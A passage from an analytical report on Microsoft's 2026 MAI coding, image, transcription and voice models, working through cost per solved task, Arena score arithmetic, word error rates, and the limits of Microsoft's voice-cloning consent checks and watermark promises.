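Per token, then, the coding model was 25% cheaper than Haiku on input and 10% cheaper on output. But a cheap model that writes twice as much saves nothing, which is why the analysts at SemiAnalysis argue that customers should look at the cost per task. A rough version multiplies the tokens written by the output price. On SWE-Bench Pro, MAI-Code-1-Flash averaged 28,000 tokens:

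28,000 × $4.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.126

Some attempts fail. If a developer keeps trying until one succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance p of success, the average number of attempts is 1/p. The cloud consultancy DoiT (2026) builds this into a formula for the cost of a correct result:

cost per correct task = C / p + L × K

C is the cost of one attempt. L is the chance that a wrong answer slips through the checks, and K is what it costs to clean up afterwards. Leaving out the clean-up for now, the June figures give:

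| Test and model | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, MAI-Code-1-Flash | $0.049 | 71.6% | $0.068 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Haiku 4.5 | $0.137 | 66.6% | $0.205 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, MAI-Code-1-Flash | $0.126 | 51.2% | $0.246 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 | $0.149 | 35.2% | $0.423 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the saving from Microsoft's model comes from failing less often than Haiku. It is only 15% cheaper per attempt, but it needs an average of 2.0 attempts to solve a task, compared with Haiku's 2.8, so the saving per solved task is 42%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the saving is 67%, or 55% using Haiku's August figures.

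Real bills are higher than this because Microsoft counted "solution tokens", which seem to exclude the large amount of text a coding agent reads from files and command output. If both models read the same amount, counting this input moves the saving per attempt towards the 25% difference in input price. The retry calculation also underestimates the cost of both models, since a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

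The cost of fixing a model's mistakes can outweigh all the other costs. Suppose fixing a wrong change takes $10 of a programmer's time. MAI-Code-1-Flash saves about 18 cents per solved task on SWE-Bench Pro, so it would lose that advantage if its mistakes went unnoticed two percentage points more often than Haiku's. Microsoft has published nothing on how often the model's mistakes go unnoticed.

MAI-Thinking-1 is harder to recommend on price. Its output price is roughly half that of Sonnet 4.6, but GitHub lists the newer Sonnet 5 at $2 for input and $10 for output, and MAI-Thinking-1 would lose its price advantage over that model if it generated 25% more tokens. Microsoft claims in its Foundry catalogue entry that MAI-Thinking-1 has the "best price-to-performance ratio" for a model of its weight class. That claim is weaker for programming because Microsoft's own small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash,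 came within two points of MAI-Thinking-1 on SWE-Bench Pro and beat it by nearly nine on Terminal-Bench 2, in a different harness. MAI-Code-1-Flash's output price is just over half that of MAI-Thinking-1.

### What developers made of it

Independent benchmark results for MAI-Code-1-Flash are hard to find, so the best outside evidence is user comments. In GitHub's discussion thread about the launch, most early comments came from people who couldn't get the model yet, and the few who had used it disagreed. One called its speed and economy "AMAZING" after several days and would choose it over Sonnet 4.6 for many tasks because of the cost, but said it skipped steps in long sessions. Another found that it made many mistakes "even for small tasks". A third liked it but went back to Haiku because MAI-Code-1-Flash couldn't process screenshots of a web page.

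In the same thread, one user was about to abandon Copilot over a 20- to 30-fold rise in costs and thought this model might be the only thing that could save it. On Hacker News, a programmers' forum, a commenter on unliftedq's post, *Kimi K2.7 Code is generally available in GitHub Copilot*, had used up the $10 allowance within days and switched to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how a typical bill changed.

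### A cheaper successor in August

GitHub replaced the model after ten weeks. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash arrived on 11 August with support for images, and GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) scheduled the original's withdrawal for 10 September.

Microsoft attributes the 73% price cut to more efficient training and serving. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) also reports that the new version uses 25% fewer tokens per task in Copilot. The model card reports 20% fewer tokens on SWE-Bench Verified but 20% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the pass rate rose from 51.7% to 62.9%. The price cut is much larger than either change in token use. By the same output-only estimate, the cost of attempting a SWE-Bench Verified task fell from about 4.9 cents to 1.0.

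Microsoft also has some evidence from real use. "Code survival", presumably the share of the model's code that developers keep, rose by 4%, and return visits rose by 9%. Both gains are modest, but these measures are harder than benchmark scores to inflate through targeted training.

In October Microsoft released a compressed version that people can run on their own computers without paying for tokens. Several people in the June thread had asked for this, but Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB of memory, which few of them will have.

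### MAI Code 2 and the half-price comparison

Microsoft announced two more coding models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. GitHub (2026) recommends MAI Code 2 for complex work such as deep debugging and changes across many files, and MAI Code 2 Flash for routine fixes and explanations. The Flash model is due to replace MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which GitHub plans to withdraw on 18 December, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*.

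Microsoft AI's main claims in the announcement were that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's quality at 5% of the price. *코파일럿 MAI Code 2* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the averages behind these claims. For the comparison, Microsoft applied a 50% promotional discount to its own prices, which ends on 17 May 2027. The last column doubles Microsoft's costs to remove the discount.

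| Model | Average pass rate | Cost per task, as Microsoft compared them | Cost per task without the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | 63.2% | $0.309 | $0.618 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | $0.761 | $0.761 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | $6.306 | $6.306 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | 61.0% | $0.052 | $0.104 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.1% | $0.080 | $0.080 |

At full price, MAI Code 2 costs 81% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, a much smaller saving than the headline figure. During the promotion, its tokens cost a quarter as much as Sol's but its tasks cost 41% as much, so it probably used around 1.6 times as many tokens, if the ratio of input to output tokens was similar for both models.

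After the promotion ends, MAI Code 2 will still cost about 10% as much per task as Opus 5.5. Part of that gap comes from Microsoft running every model at maximum reasoning effort. Opus tokens cost eight times as much as MAI Code 2's discounted ones, but its tasks cost 20 times as much, so Opus used perhaps two and a half times as many tokens. A developer who ran Opus at a slightly lower effort setting would probably pay a good deal less than $6.31 per task, and might lose little quality on ordinary tasks.

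MAI Code 2 also compares better with Opus 5.5 on some tests than on others, which the averages don't show. It beat Opus on two of the four tests, DeepSWE 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Microsoft's figures as broken down in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026). On SWE-Atlas it scored 43.1% to Opus's 57.5%. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, concludes that it suits high-volume work in Copilot but can't simply replace Opus on complex jobs across a whole project. Microsoft warns that neither new model is tuned for very long agentic tasks.

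During the promotion, Flash costs 65% as much per task as GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model. At full price it would cost 30% more per task, and its higher pass rate doesn't quite make up for that. Each solved task would cost about 17 cents, against 14.5 for Luna. On its *MAI Code 2 and Flash* product page, Microsoft AI also claims that Flash performs 12% better than Claude Haiku 5.5 at a fifth of the cost. Without the discount, it would be two-fifths of the cost. Haiku 5.5's price rises fivefold when a request exceeds 100,000 input tokens, so the cost comparison may depend heavily on how many requests in the tests were that long.

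In a blind comparison of web interfaces, 258 annotators preferred MAI Code 2's work to GPT-6.1 Sol's 64% of the time, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026). TrustList, a software directory, found no independent test of the model. Outsiders have few ways to test it because it launched only in Copilot. Microsoft has promised to bring it to OpenRouter and other services but has given no dates. MAI Code 2 Flash is in a limited preview on Foundry as well as in Copilot (TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash*, 2026).

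### Who keeps the savings?

Developers who spend more than their monthly allowance gain the most, because each cut in a model's list price lowers their bill. In five months, the output price of Microsoft's small coding model fell from about $4.50 per million tokens to $1.20 and then to about $0.25, or $0.50 without the promotion. The $0.25 and $0.50 figures assume, as 송 reports, that Flash costs a tenth as much per token as MAI Code 2.

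Someone who stays within the allowance pays the same $10 whichever model they use. A cheaper model lets them do more within that allowance, but if they don't, Microsoft keeps the savings. Microsoft presumably also avoids paying Anthropic whenever Copilot sends a request to an MAI model instead of Claude. Copilot chooses the model on the Auto setting, and GitHub doesn't disclose which model it uses for automatic code reviews, so customers can't easily check whether they paid a lower price when they got a cheaper model.

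Prices have also fallen partly because of competition. GitHub lists Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, at most half the price of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. A developer who used none of Microsoft's models could still have cut the price they paid for a small model by 90% since June by moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. Microsoft's models may have led competitors to lower their prices, but there is no direct evidence of this.

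Microsoft probably gained more than its customers in June. It had just stopped absorbing the cost of heavy Copilot use, and the new model only reduced the effect of a price increase that Microsoft's own subsidiary had imposed. From August, developers got a larger share of the benefit, at least those who buy extra credits. We can't calculate how much larger, because Microsoft doesn't publish what the models cost to run or any saving from its own chips. The next clear test is in May 2027, when the promotion on MAI Code 2 ends and Microsoft has to decide whether to let the price double.

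## Did MAI-Image-2.5 beat Google's Nano Banana?

MAI-Image-2.5 narrowly beat Nano Banana at editing pictures. Based on the scores Microsoft cited at Build, people comparing edits without knowing which model made them would choose Microsoft's about 52% of the time. MAI-Image-2.5 was roughly level with Nano Banana 2 at generating pictures from text. OpenAI had a higher-scoring model for both tasks, and Microsoft's later image models have mostly competed with OpenAI's for first place.

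### What the models do

MAI-Image-2.5 and its cheaper, faster Flash version make pictures from written descriptions and edit existing ones. Microsoft AI's launch post, *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, gives examples of edits that leave the rest of the picture unchanged, such as removing motion blur or adding an object with the right perspective and shadows. The model should also keep a person's face recognisable when the pose or expression changes.

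The larger model has 20 billion parameters, not counting those that convert its input into numbers, according to Microsoft AI's model card. Its images can have up to 1,048,576 pixels, enough for a 1024 × 1024 square or a 2048 × 512 banner. Microsoft began training it on 17 April 2026 and was still training it at launch.

The card also names the training method, flow matching. In its common form, the developer blends a training picture with random noise:

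x = (1 − t)·noise + t·picture

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the finished picture). The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict the picture minus the noise, which is the direction from noise to picture. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the picture, its brightness at t = 0.5 is 0.5, and the right prediction is +0.6. To make a picture, the trained model starts from noise and moves in the direction it predicts at each step. The card doesn't give the number of steps or the way the network takes in a picture it has to edit.

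Nano Banana is Google's name for the image models it builds on Gemini, its main family of AI models. Microsoft compared MAI-Image-2.5 with two of them. Nano Banana Pro, based on Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. Nano Banana 2 is based on the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash. Suleyman mentioned Nano Banana 2 in the keynote, while Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, mentioned Nano Banana Pro that day, according to Thurrott.

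### How votes become a score

Both comparisons rely on Arena, the site formerly called LMArena, where visitors vote between pictures that two unnamed models made from the same request. Arena then gives every model a score, choosing the scores so that they predict the votes as closely as possible. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

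The result depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The table applies the formula to the 2 June scores for single-image editing, which Microsoft AI cited in a footnote to the keynote.

| Model | Arena score | Expected vote share for MAI-Image-2.5 against it |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1403 ± 9 | – |
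| Nano Banana 2 | 1389 ± 4 | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro, at 2K resolution | 1388 ± 3 | 52.2% |

For Nano Banana 2, the calculation is 1 / (1 + 10^(−14/400)) = 1 / 1.923 = 0.52. This is a prediction rather than a count of direct contests, because each score also reflects votes against other models. Confirming a 52% preference from direct contests alone would take about 2,400 of them.

The margins of error are probably 95% confidence intervals, although Microsoft doesn't define them. If the errors are independent, the margin on the lead over Nano Banana 2 is √(9² + 4²), or about 10 points, so the true lead plausibly lies between 4 and 24 points. With a lead of that size, MAI-Image-2.5 would win between 50.6% and 53.4% of votes against Nano Banana 2. The lead was probably real, but few people would notice it in ordinary use.

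Microsoft's margin of error is wider because its model was new and had fewer votes. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so MAI-Image-2.5 may have had about a fifth as many as Nano Banana 2. For its chart of 12 types of edit, Microsoft used votes from only two days, 31 May and 1 June, and included any type with at least 100 contests. With 100 contests, chance alone can move a win rate by ten percentage points, so the chart doesn't reliably show which kinds of edit the model does best.

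An Arena vote also doesn't directly test one of Microsoft's main promises, that an edit changes only what the user asked to change. A visitor may choose the more attractive picture without noticing that the model has slightly altered a label in the background. For a company editing product photographs, that mistake could matter more than how attractive the picture is.

### Second at editing, third from text

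MAI-Image-2.5 took second place only in editing. Ubergizmo's *Microsoft Launches New AI to Rival Google Nano Banana in Image Generation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI GPT-Image model was still ahead. That model was probably GPT Image 2, because Microsoft claims in its launch post that MAI-Image-2.5 scored higher than the older GPT-Image-1.5.

Microsoft reported that MAI-Image-2.5 ranked third in text-to-image generation, where the model works from a description alone. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* placed it level with Google's model and clearly behind OpenAI's Image-2. The article doesn't identify the second model ahead of Microsoft's. It may have been Nano Banana 2, since Nano Banana Pro is the only Google model Microsoft claims to have passed in this ranking.

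Microsoft also described the same results differently in two documents published on the same day. The launch post says MAI-Image-2.5's scores "surpass" those of GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, while the model card says it is "on par with" them. The model's lead in editing was only 15 points, so the card's wording is closer to what a user would experience.

The improvement over Microsoft's previous model was much clearer. In the model card's text-to-image ratings, MAI-Image-2.5 scored 1254 and MAI-Image-2 scored 1190, so voters would prefer the new model about 59% of the time. Its score rose most for drawing legible text (92 points) and least for photorealistic scenes (46 points).

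Even so, MAI-Image-2.5 didn't move up the Arena ranking. MAI-Image-2 had also entered in third place, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). Microsoft gained 64 points between March and May but stayed third because OpenAI had released a stronger model.

### Was it the best value?

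Suleyman claimed "market-leading quality per dollar" for the two image models. To support the claim, Microsoft combined Arena scores for both tasks with estimates of what Microsoft, OpenAI and Google would charge for 1,000 pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels, based on their public prices in May 2026.

For billing, pictures count as tokens too. These are the June prices per million tokens:

| Model | Text input | Image input | Image output |
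|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $47.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | $1.75 | $1.75 | $19.50 |

The launch post doesn't give the number of tokens per picture, so a customer can't work out the price of 1,000 pictures from this list. If each picture took 1,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, 1,000 pictures would cost $47 with the larger model and $19.50 with Flash, plus a little for the prompts. Editing would cost more because the customer also pays for the original pictures, which at 1,000 tokens each would add $8 with the larger model. Microsoft's comparison is for "image generations" and seems to leave this charge out, although editing was the task where its model ranked higher.

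Quality per dollar is also hard to define with Arena scores, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose one model scores 1403 and costs $40 per 1,000 pictures, and another scores 1200 and costs $30. The second gets 40 points per dollar and the first about 35, but voters would prefer the first model's pictures about 76% of the time. Microsoft didn't explain in June how it combined score and price. A more useful test would be whether any competitor both scored higher and cost less.

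The method covers only three companies, so it can't show who led the whole market. It also compares prices at about one megapixel, the most MAI-Image-2.5 can produce, while the Nano Banana Pro entry that Microsoft cites for editing was for 2K pictures. A designer who needs a large picture would have to enlarge one from MAI-Image-2.5. The method also leaves out failed attempts, which cost customers money, as they do with the coding models.

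### PowerPoint, OneDrive and safeguards

Most people who use the model will probably never see its name. In PowerPoint, it makes illustrations and whole slides from a description. In OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, it edits personal photos, such as by removing a distracting object or tidying a background. Until about a year before MAI-Image-2 appeared, Microsoft made the images in Bing and Copilot almost entirely with OpenAI's models, The Next Web reported.

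Microsoft filters both requests and generated images for harmful content, and Suleyman promised that all outputs would carry a watermark. Microsoft's testers attacked the model before and after developers added protections, and reported the weaknesses they found so they could be fixed. The model card describes this testing but doesn't report how many attacks succeeded. It lists depictions of public figures and copies of trademarked material among the common risks of image models.

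Keeping faces consistent lets someone improve a family photograph without changing what a relative looks like, but it would also make a faked picture of a real person more convincing. Microsoft rules out using the model for impersonation. It also advises people to check pictures before using them in news, legal, medical, financial or identity-related work, because the model can invent plausible but false details.

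The hands-on accounts Microsoft publishes are about a successor, MAI Image 2.7. Tao Zhang of Manus, an AI agent company, says on Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.7* product page that the model's edits were "accurate, consistent and quick". Wirestock, a supplier of visual training data, tried the model on a range of practical tasks and calls it "a genuine leap forward". Microsoft selected these comments, and they mention no failures, so they are little evidence of how often an edit goes wrong.

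### The rankings after June

Microsoft released a new version of its image model roughly every two months. It reported most of the later results from Artificial Analysis, a separate site that ranks image models. Scores there can't be compared directly with Arena's, because each site sets its own scale and ranks a different mix of models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Ranking | Editing | Text-to-image |
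|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | MAI-Image-2.5 | Arena | 2nd | 3rd |
| 19 August | MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | Artificial Analysis | 1st | 7th |
| 25 August | MAI-Image-2.6-Preview | Artificial Analysis | 1st | 2nd |
| 4 September | MAI-Image-2.6 | Arena | 2nd | 2nd |
| 27 October | MAI-Image-2.7-Preview | Artificial Analysis | 2nd | Not yet offered |
| 16 November | MAI-Image-2.7 | Artificial Analysis | 1st | – |

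The Pro version, released in preview on 23 July, was much better at editing images than at generating them from text, according to the Artificial Analysis results in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026). MAI-Image-2.6 closed much of that gap, ranking first for editing and second for text-to-image, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026) reported six days later.

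MAI-Image-2.6's win over Google was also clearer than the one in June. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) put it ahead of every Google model for text-to-image and 79 points above MAI-Image-2.5, enough to win about 61% of votes against the older model. 0dev's *Microsoft AI's MAI-Image-2.6 Reaches #2 on Text-to-Image Arena Leaderboard*, an anonymous repost and so a weak source, gives its score as 1,336, which was 20 points ahead of xAI's Grok and 45 behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2. By the same account, MAI-Image-2.5 had already slipped from third place to tenth.

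MAI-Image-2.6 also removed some of the June model's limits. It could combine people, products and styles from several pictures, look up information on the web, and make pictures at up to 1.5K resolution, according to Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026). Microsoft claimed that the model had the "best price-per-Elo performance in the world". Elo is the usual name for scores like Arena's, so this claim has the same problem as any ratio of Arena points to dollars.

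OpenAI then regained first place in editing. When Microsoft previewed MAI-Image-2.7 on 27 October, it scored 1,193 on Artificial Analysis, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst but ahead of Google's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026). Microsoft released the finished version with six other models on 17 November. It scored 1,215, four points ahead of the newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, according to 杨 (2026) on the Chinese technology news site DoNews. If the scale works like Arena's, a four-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes, which is practically a tie.

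The price difference was much larger. Microsoft said MAI-Image-2.7 cost about $35 per 1,000 pictures, a fifth of the cost of OpenAI's model, and that its Flash version cost $10. That implies about $175 per 1,000 for OpenAI's model, which ran at a setting labelled "max". A lower setting might cost less, and 杨 notes Microsoft's caution that the comparison depends on the configuration and the task. Still, getting similar votes at a fifth of the price is a stronger argument for Microsoft's model than its four-point lead.

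Google's known responses during this period were modest. By 1 July, it had released Nano Banana 2 Lite, a faster and cheaper model for generating images in bulk, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*. In October, gen-ai.news' *Google is preparing Nano Banana 3 Pro upgrade* (2026) described references in Google's code to a more powerful model based on Gemini 4. Google doesn't appear to have released that model by early December, so Microsoft's lead in the autumn was over models from an older generation of Gemini.

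## What can the transcription and speech models do?

MAI-Transcribe-1.5 turns recordings into text, and MAI-Voice-2 turns text into speech. In Microsoft's tests, the transcription model made fewer errors across 43 languages than three well-known rivals, but it placed third in an outside ranking for English. Listeners liked MAI-Voice-2 about as much as recordings of real people. Microsoft restricts who can use it to copy a voice, but the launch documents include no tests of those restrictions or of the promised watermark.

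### How accurate is MAI-Transcribe-1.5?

The usual measure of a transcription model is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the model got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says 50 words and the transcript gets two wrong, leaves out one and adds one, the error rate is 4/50, or 8%.

Microsoft's main evidence comes from FLEURS, a public collection of recordings in which people read sentences aloud. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) gives these averages over the 43 languages the model supports:

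| Model | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 4.86% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5.63% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | 5.73% |

The model makes about one error fewer than Scribe v2 in every 150 words. According to a footnote to Microsoft AI's keynote transcript, it came first in 18 of the 43 languages, so at least one of the three rivals matched or beat it in the other 25. A model can have the best average without winning most languages if it is close behind in many and far ahead in a few difficult ones. For a company that only needs Polish, the results for Polish are therefore more useful than the average.

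The average also hides differences between languages. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5*, a page on Foundry Labs, gives a FLEURS error rate of 3.7% instead of 4.86%. The lower figure probably covers only the 25 languages of the previous model. If so, the 18 new languages average about 6.5%:

(43 × 4.86 − 25 × 3.7) / 18 ≈ 6.5

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) claims that the model added new languages "without compromising accuracy". That may be true for the original 25 languages, where the error rate fell slightly from 3.9%, but customers should probably expect more mistakes in the new ones, which include Assamese, Odia and Estonian.

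In the keynote, Suleyman called MAI-Transcribe-1.5 "the best transcription model in the world". On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) ranked it third for accuracy in English, with an error rate of 2.4%, behind Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (1.7%) and Scribe v2 (2.2%). Microsoft's model came second on a set of parliamentary speeches, fourth on company earnings calls and fifth on speech addressed to voice agents.

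Microsoft's launch post also reports the third place. Suleyman's claim holds only for the average over these 43 languages, in a test that Microsoft ran against three rivals it chose. Alibaba's model, the leader in English, was not one of them.

### Speed, names and price

The claim that the model is "up to 5x faster" than its rivals is based on Artificial Analysis' speed factor, the number of seconds of audio a model transcribes in one second. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 scored about 276, so it transcribes an hour of audio in about 13 seconds. A model one-fifth as fast would take about 65 seconds.

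Microsoft's "up to" figure is the largest speed gap between its model and the rivals it chose for comparison. Artificial Analysis found that the model was still more than twice as fast as the next fastest of the ten most accurate models. The difference matters most to a company transcribing thousands of hours of archived calls, since someone waiting for the transcript of a single meeting would save less than a minute.

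The speed factor is also a poor guide to live use, because MAI-Transcribe-1.5 transcribes only finished recordings, of at most two hours. According to the model card, users can make live captions by cutting the audio into chunks, but no text can appear until a chunk ends. The June model also lacked diarization, the ability to tell which speaker said what, so it couldn't by itself produce a meeting transcript with names attached.

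Customers can give the transcription model a list of up to 200 names or technical terms, which it favours when the sound and context fit. In an example from Microsoft AI's launch post, someone assigns jobs to five colleagues in 46 words. Without the list, the transcript turns Aoife into "Oif" and Xochitl into "Societal", and misspells Shaun and Søren. The word error rate is only 8.7%, but four of the five names are wrong. With the list, all five are right. Microsoft reports that the feature reduced errors on FLEURS by up to 30%, but doesn't explain how it chose the terms for that test. Customers who can't predict which names will come up would benefit less.

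The price in June was $0.36 per hour of audio, so transcribing 10,000 hours of customer calls would cost $3,600. Microsoft called the model the most cost-effective from any "hyper-scaler", meaning the largest cloud companies. For this comparison, it named only Google's Gemini and its own Azure Speech, leaving out specialists such as ElevenLabs.

Microsoft was adding the model to Copilot, Teams, GitHub and Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its software for customer service departments. It was also putting MAI-Voice-2 into Dynamics 365 Contact Center and Visual Studio Code.

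### What MAI-Voice-2 adds

Microsoft's first voice model spoke only English. MAI-Voice-2 covers 15 languages in 18 regional varieties, including separate versions of Spanish for Spain and Mexico. It can also switch between Hindi and English, or Spanish and English, mid-sentence.

Developers control the delivery with tags such as "sad", "whispered" or "excited", which they can apply to single sentences. They can also ask for a role, such as the sports commentator who describes an egret catching a fish in one of the samples in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026).

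The model can copy a voice from a short sample clip supplied with the text to read, a method called zero-shot voice prompting. The clip affects only that piece of speech and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the developer doesn't need further training or a separate model for each voice. A company could use this to give all its products the same voice in every supported language.

In Microsoft's listening tests, people preferred MAI-Voice-2 to its predecessor 72% of the time. A second test, in 11 languages, compared MAI-Voice-2 with recordings of real people. Of 2,222 responses, 45.5% favoured the model, 44% favoured the human and 10.5% were ties. The gap between model and human is small enough to be chance. This test doesn't establish Microsoft's claim that the generated speech is "indistinguishable" from recordings of the same voice, since listeners might hear which voice is artificial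 and still like both equally. The launch post doesn't compare MAI-Voice-2 with other companies' speech models, so it gives a buyer little help in choosing between them.

MAI-Voice-2 costs $22 per million characters. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, counting spaces, an hour of speech uses 54,000 characters and costs about $1.19. The launch post promotes the model for "production voice experiences", but Microsoft's developer guide, *MAI-Voice-2-Preview*, calls it a public preview and advises against using it in production.

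The larger model also favors natural delivery over speed. Microsoft (2026) says the faster MAI-Voice-2-Flash, which is meant for conversations, supports the same languages and voice copying.

### Can someone clone a voice without permission?

Fraudsters can use a copied voice to impersonate a relative or a chief executive on the phone, and a few seconds of audio are easy to take from a public video. Microsoft therefore keeps voice copying behind several checks, which Microsoft AI sets out in the model card:

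1. The customer applies for access through Azure's review process for restricted voice features.
2. If Microsoft approves, the customer can use the programming interface for personal voices.
3. The customer uploads the sample clip with a recorded statement in which the speaker consents.
4. The service creates a voice profile, which the customer can then use to generate speech.

On this basis, Microsoft AI claims in the launch post that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible," which is too strong for the evidence. The checks should stop casual misuse, because an anonymous person can't simply upload a clip, and Microsoft can close the account of an approved customer who abuses the service. But a determined fraudster might make a fake consent statement with another company's voice model. In the launch post and model card, Microsoft reports no attempts to get past the checks this way and gives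 no figures for refused applications or detected misuse. It also describes no red teaming there, although it does in the report on MAI-Thinking-1.

There is even less information about watermarking. An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that software can detect but listeners shouldn't notice. Suleyman promised to watermark all outputs, which covers speech as well as images. But Microsoft AI's keynote transcript doesn't describe the method, and neither the launch post nor the model card for MAI-Voice-2 mentions a watermark.

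To judge the watermark, outsiders would need to know how often a detector finds it, how often the detector wrongly flags a real voice, and whether the watermark survives compression, background noise or a phone line. They would also need access to a detector. Even a reliable watermark mainly helps investigators or websites that check uploaded audio. A person answering a fraudulent call wouldn't be warned unless the phone company or the phone checked for the watermark.

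### The models that followed

Microsoft released successors to both June models within four months, and has since updated the transcription model again. The English error rates below are from Artificial Analysis, which ranks batch and live models separately.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Languages | Error rate in English | Time to transcribe an hour | Price per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
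| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 2 June | 43 | 2.4% | Under 15 seconds | $0.36 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 3 September | 60 | 2.0% | 10 seconds | $0.10, promotional |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 1 October | 60 | 2.5% | Live | $0.54, promotional |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | 3 December | 65 | Not given | Under 6 seconds | $0.10 |

MAI-Transcribe-2 added diarization, one of the main features missing from the June model, and a time stamp for every word, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026). The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), makes an even bolder claim than Suleyman did in June. But the company's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*, lists the model second in the Artificial Analysis ranking.

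eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* puts the $0.10 rate at 72% below the June rate. But Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Transcribe-2 for Faster, Cheaper Transcription* says the new rate is introductory and runs only to the end of 2026. It also says that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe supports more than 85 languages and Scribe v2 more than 90.

The streaming model was Microsoft's first for live speech. It produces a draft about a tenth of a second after receiving the audio, revises it as more words arrive, and then finalizes it. According to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026), it had the lowest word error rate of the 38 live models that Artificial Analysis tested, and its final text was ready 0.13 seconds after the speaker stopped. The previous leader, xAI's Grok Voice Transcribe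 2.0, had an error rate of 2.7% and took 0.49 seconds. Cartesia's Ink-2 was faster than both, at 0.07 seconds, but had an error rate of 4.0%.

Microsoft's live transcription costs more than five times as much as its batch service and lacks diarization, time stamps and the list of special terms. At $9 per 1,000 minutes, it also costs more than the live models from ElevenLabs and Deepgram, which both charge $6.50, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026).

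Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) gives the company a stronger claim to lead in many languages than it had in June. The December model came first on DavidAI's leaderboard, which uses unscripted conversations between native speakers in 21 languages. These are closer to real meetings than sentences read aloud. Nvidia's Nemotron did better on English meetings, where the test also covers who said what. MAI-Transcribe-2.5 accepts up to 10,000 special terms, enough for a hospital's list of medicines. Microsoft also reports a FLEURS average of 4.5% over 64 languages, which can't be compared directly with the June model's 4.86% because the languages differ.

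The speech model MAI-Voice-2.1 extends support to 23 languages. Listeners preferred it to MAI-Voice-2 in 59% of 5,032 judgements, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1*. The price stayed at $22 per million characters, while the new Flash version costs $15 and takes about 45 milliseconds to process a request instead of 550. According to the same page, customers can capture "any voice from a short reference clip", but can use only authorised, consented voices.

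In a voice agent built from these models, one model transcribes the caller, a language model writes a reply, and another model reads it out. The October versions of the transcription and speech models together add less than a fifth of a second, so most of the remaining wait is likely to come from the language model and the network. The agent still has to decide when the caller has finished speaking, and people often interrupt or hesitate.

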